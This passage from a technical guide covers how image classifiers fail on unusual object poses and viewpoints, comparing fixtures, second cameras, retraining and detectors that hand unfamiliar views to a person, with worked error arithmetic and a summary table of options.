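The model in the earlier example is 95% accurate on usual poses and 20% accurate on unusual ones. If a chute cuts the share of unusual poses from 40% to 5%, overall accuracy rises from 65% to about 91% without retraining. The model is still only 20% accurate on the unusual poses that remain, so overall accuracy will fall again if the chute wears out or someone removes it. The team should record how often unusual poses occur and set a limit at which the system stops.

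A second camera helps most with accidental viewpoints, because an object that is edge-on to one camera is easy to see from the side. It helps less when both views fail on the same objects. Suppose each view gives the right label 90% of the time. If errors are independent, both views are right for 81% of objects, only one is right for 18%, and both are wrong for 1%. A system that accepts only matching labels would then mislabel at most 1% of objects and have to look again at 18% to 19%. If both views instead give the same wrong label to the same objects, the system mislabels 10% and can't detect the errors by comparing labels. A mug lying on its side is in an unusual pose for both cameras, so the team has to measure how often both views fail on the same objects.

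Giving both images to one vision-language model may create new errors. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes false answers to questions about several views as a largely unsolved problem. It may be safer to have the model label each image separately and then compare the labels with ordinary software.

### Handing unfamiliar views to a person

A system can also decline to answer when an input looks unfamiliar. This makes sense for objects of an unknown kind, for which the model has no correct label, but it does have one for an overturned bus. Alcorn and colleagues argue that a classifier should label known objects correctly in odd poses. They also argue that a self-driving car needs to estimate at least some properties of an object in its way, because rejecting the object as unknown doesn't help the car avoid harm.

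Whether rejection is acceptable depends on what happens next. A sorting robot can put an unrecognised item aside, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m every second, which leaves a person little time to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues found that when viewing time was limited, people were about as unreliable as the networks on unusual poses, so handing over to a person at the last moment would not help much.

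Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise unstable views, and these were right for 72% to 77% of frames from real videos. This accuracy is of limited use because unstable views are rare. If 30 of 1,000 frames are unstable and a classifier is right 75% of the time on both kinds, it will flag about 22 unstable frames and 243 stable ones. A person would then have to check 265 frames, more than nine in ten of them stable.

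CLIP can also mislabel a stable view or correctly label an unstable one. On the real videos, it gave the right label for 79% of stable views, 68% of uncommon ones and 48% of accidental ones. The roughly 728 stable frames that the detector lets through would therefore still contain about 156 errors. Such a detector can warn about difficult views, but it can't replace measuring how many errors it misses.

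Using low confidence to flag wrong answers is no safer. If a system accepted every answer that the retrained AlexNet gave with a probability above 0.7, roughly three-quarters or more of the accepted answers for held-out objects would be wrong.

A team that plans to hand difficult images to a person should test the detector on new objects in the poses the team expects, and count both the errors the detector catches and the correct answers it sends for review. The detector needs retesting whenever the model changes, because which views are unfamiliar depends on the model.

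### Choosing an option

Several of these options can be combined, for example by retraining the model to close common gaps and adding a second camera for accidental viewpoints. Any change to the model also requires repeating the original tests on ordinary poses.

| Type of gap | Option | Retest needed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera or object turns only within the image plane | Rotate the training photographs or use a rotation-equivariant network | Photographs of new objects with the camera or object really turned | Views that reveal other surfaces |
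| Missing poses of a fixed list of objects | Add images of those objects in the missing poses | New images of the same objects in the real setting | New versions or packaging |
| Missing poses of objects that keep changing | Add random views of many objects, then search for bad views as in VIAT | Held-out objects in random poses, a fresh search, and real photographs | Gains on renders that don't carry over to photographs |
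| A pretrained vision-language model fails on unusual views | Choose a better model or tune this one | Held-out objects and every other task in the product | Loss of other abilities |
| Missing poses of a few rigid categories, with pose labels available | Use a model with a 3D shape for each category | Unseen poses, including the underside, and running time | Surfaces absent from the training images |
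| The view hides the object's shape | Add a second camera or move the first | Pairs of views of the same object | Both views failing together |
| Unusual poses that equipment can prevent | Fix the camera or guide the objects | Accuracy on the permitted poses and a count of the others in use | Wear, bumps and removed equipment |
| Rare poses, with time for a person to look | Detect unfamiliar views and hand them over | Errors caught and correct answers handed over, on new objects | Confident errors that nobody checks |
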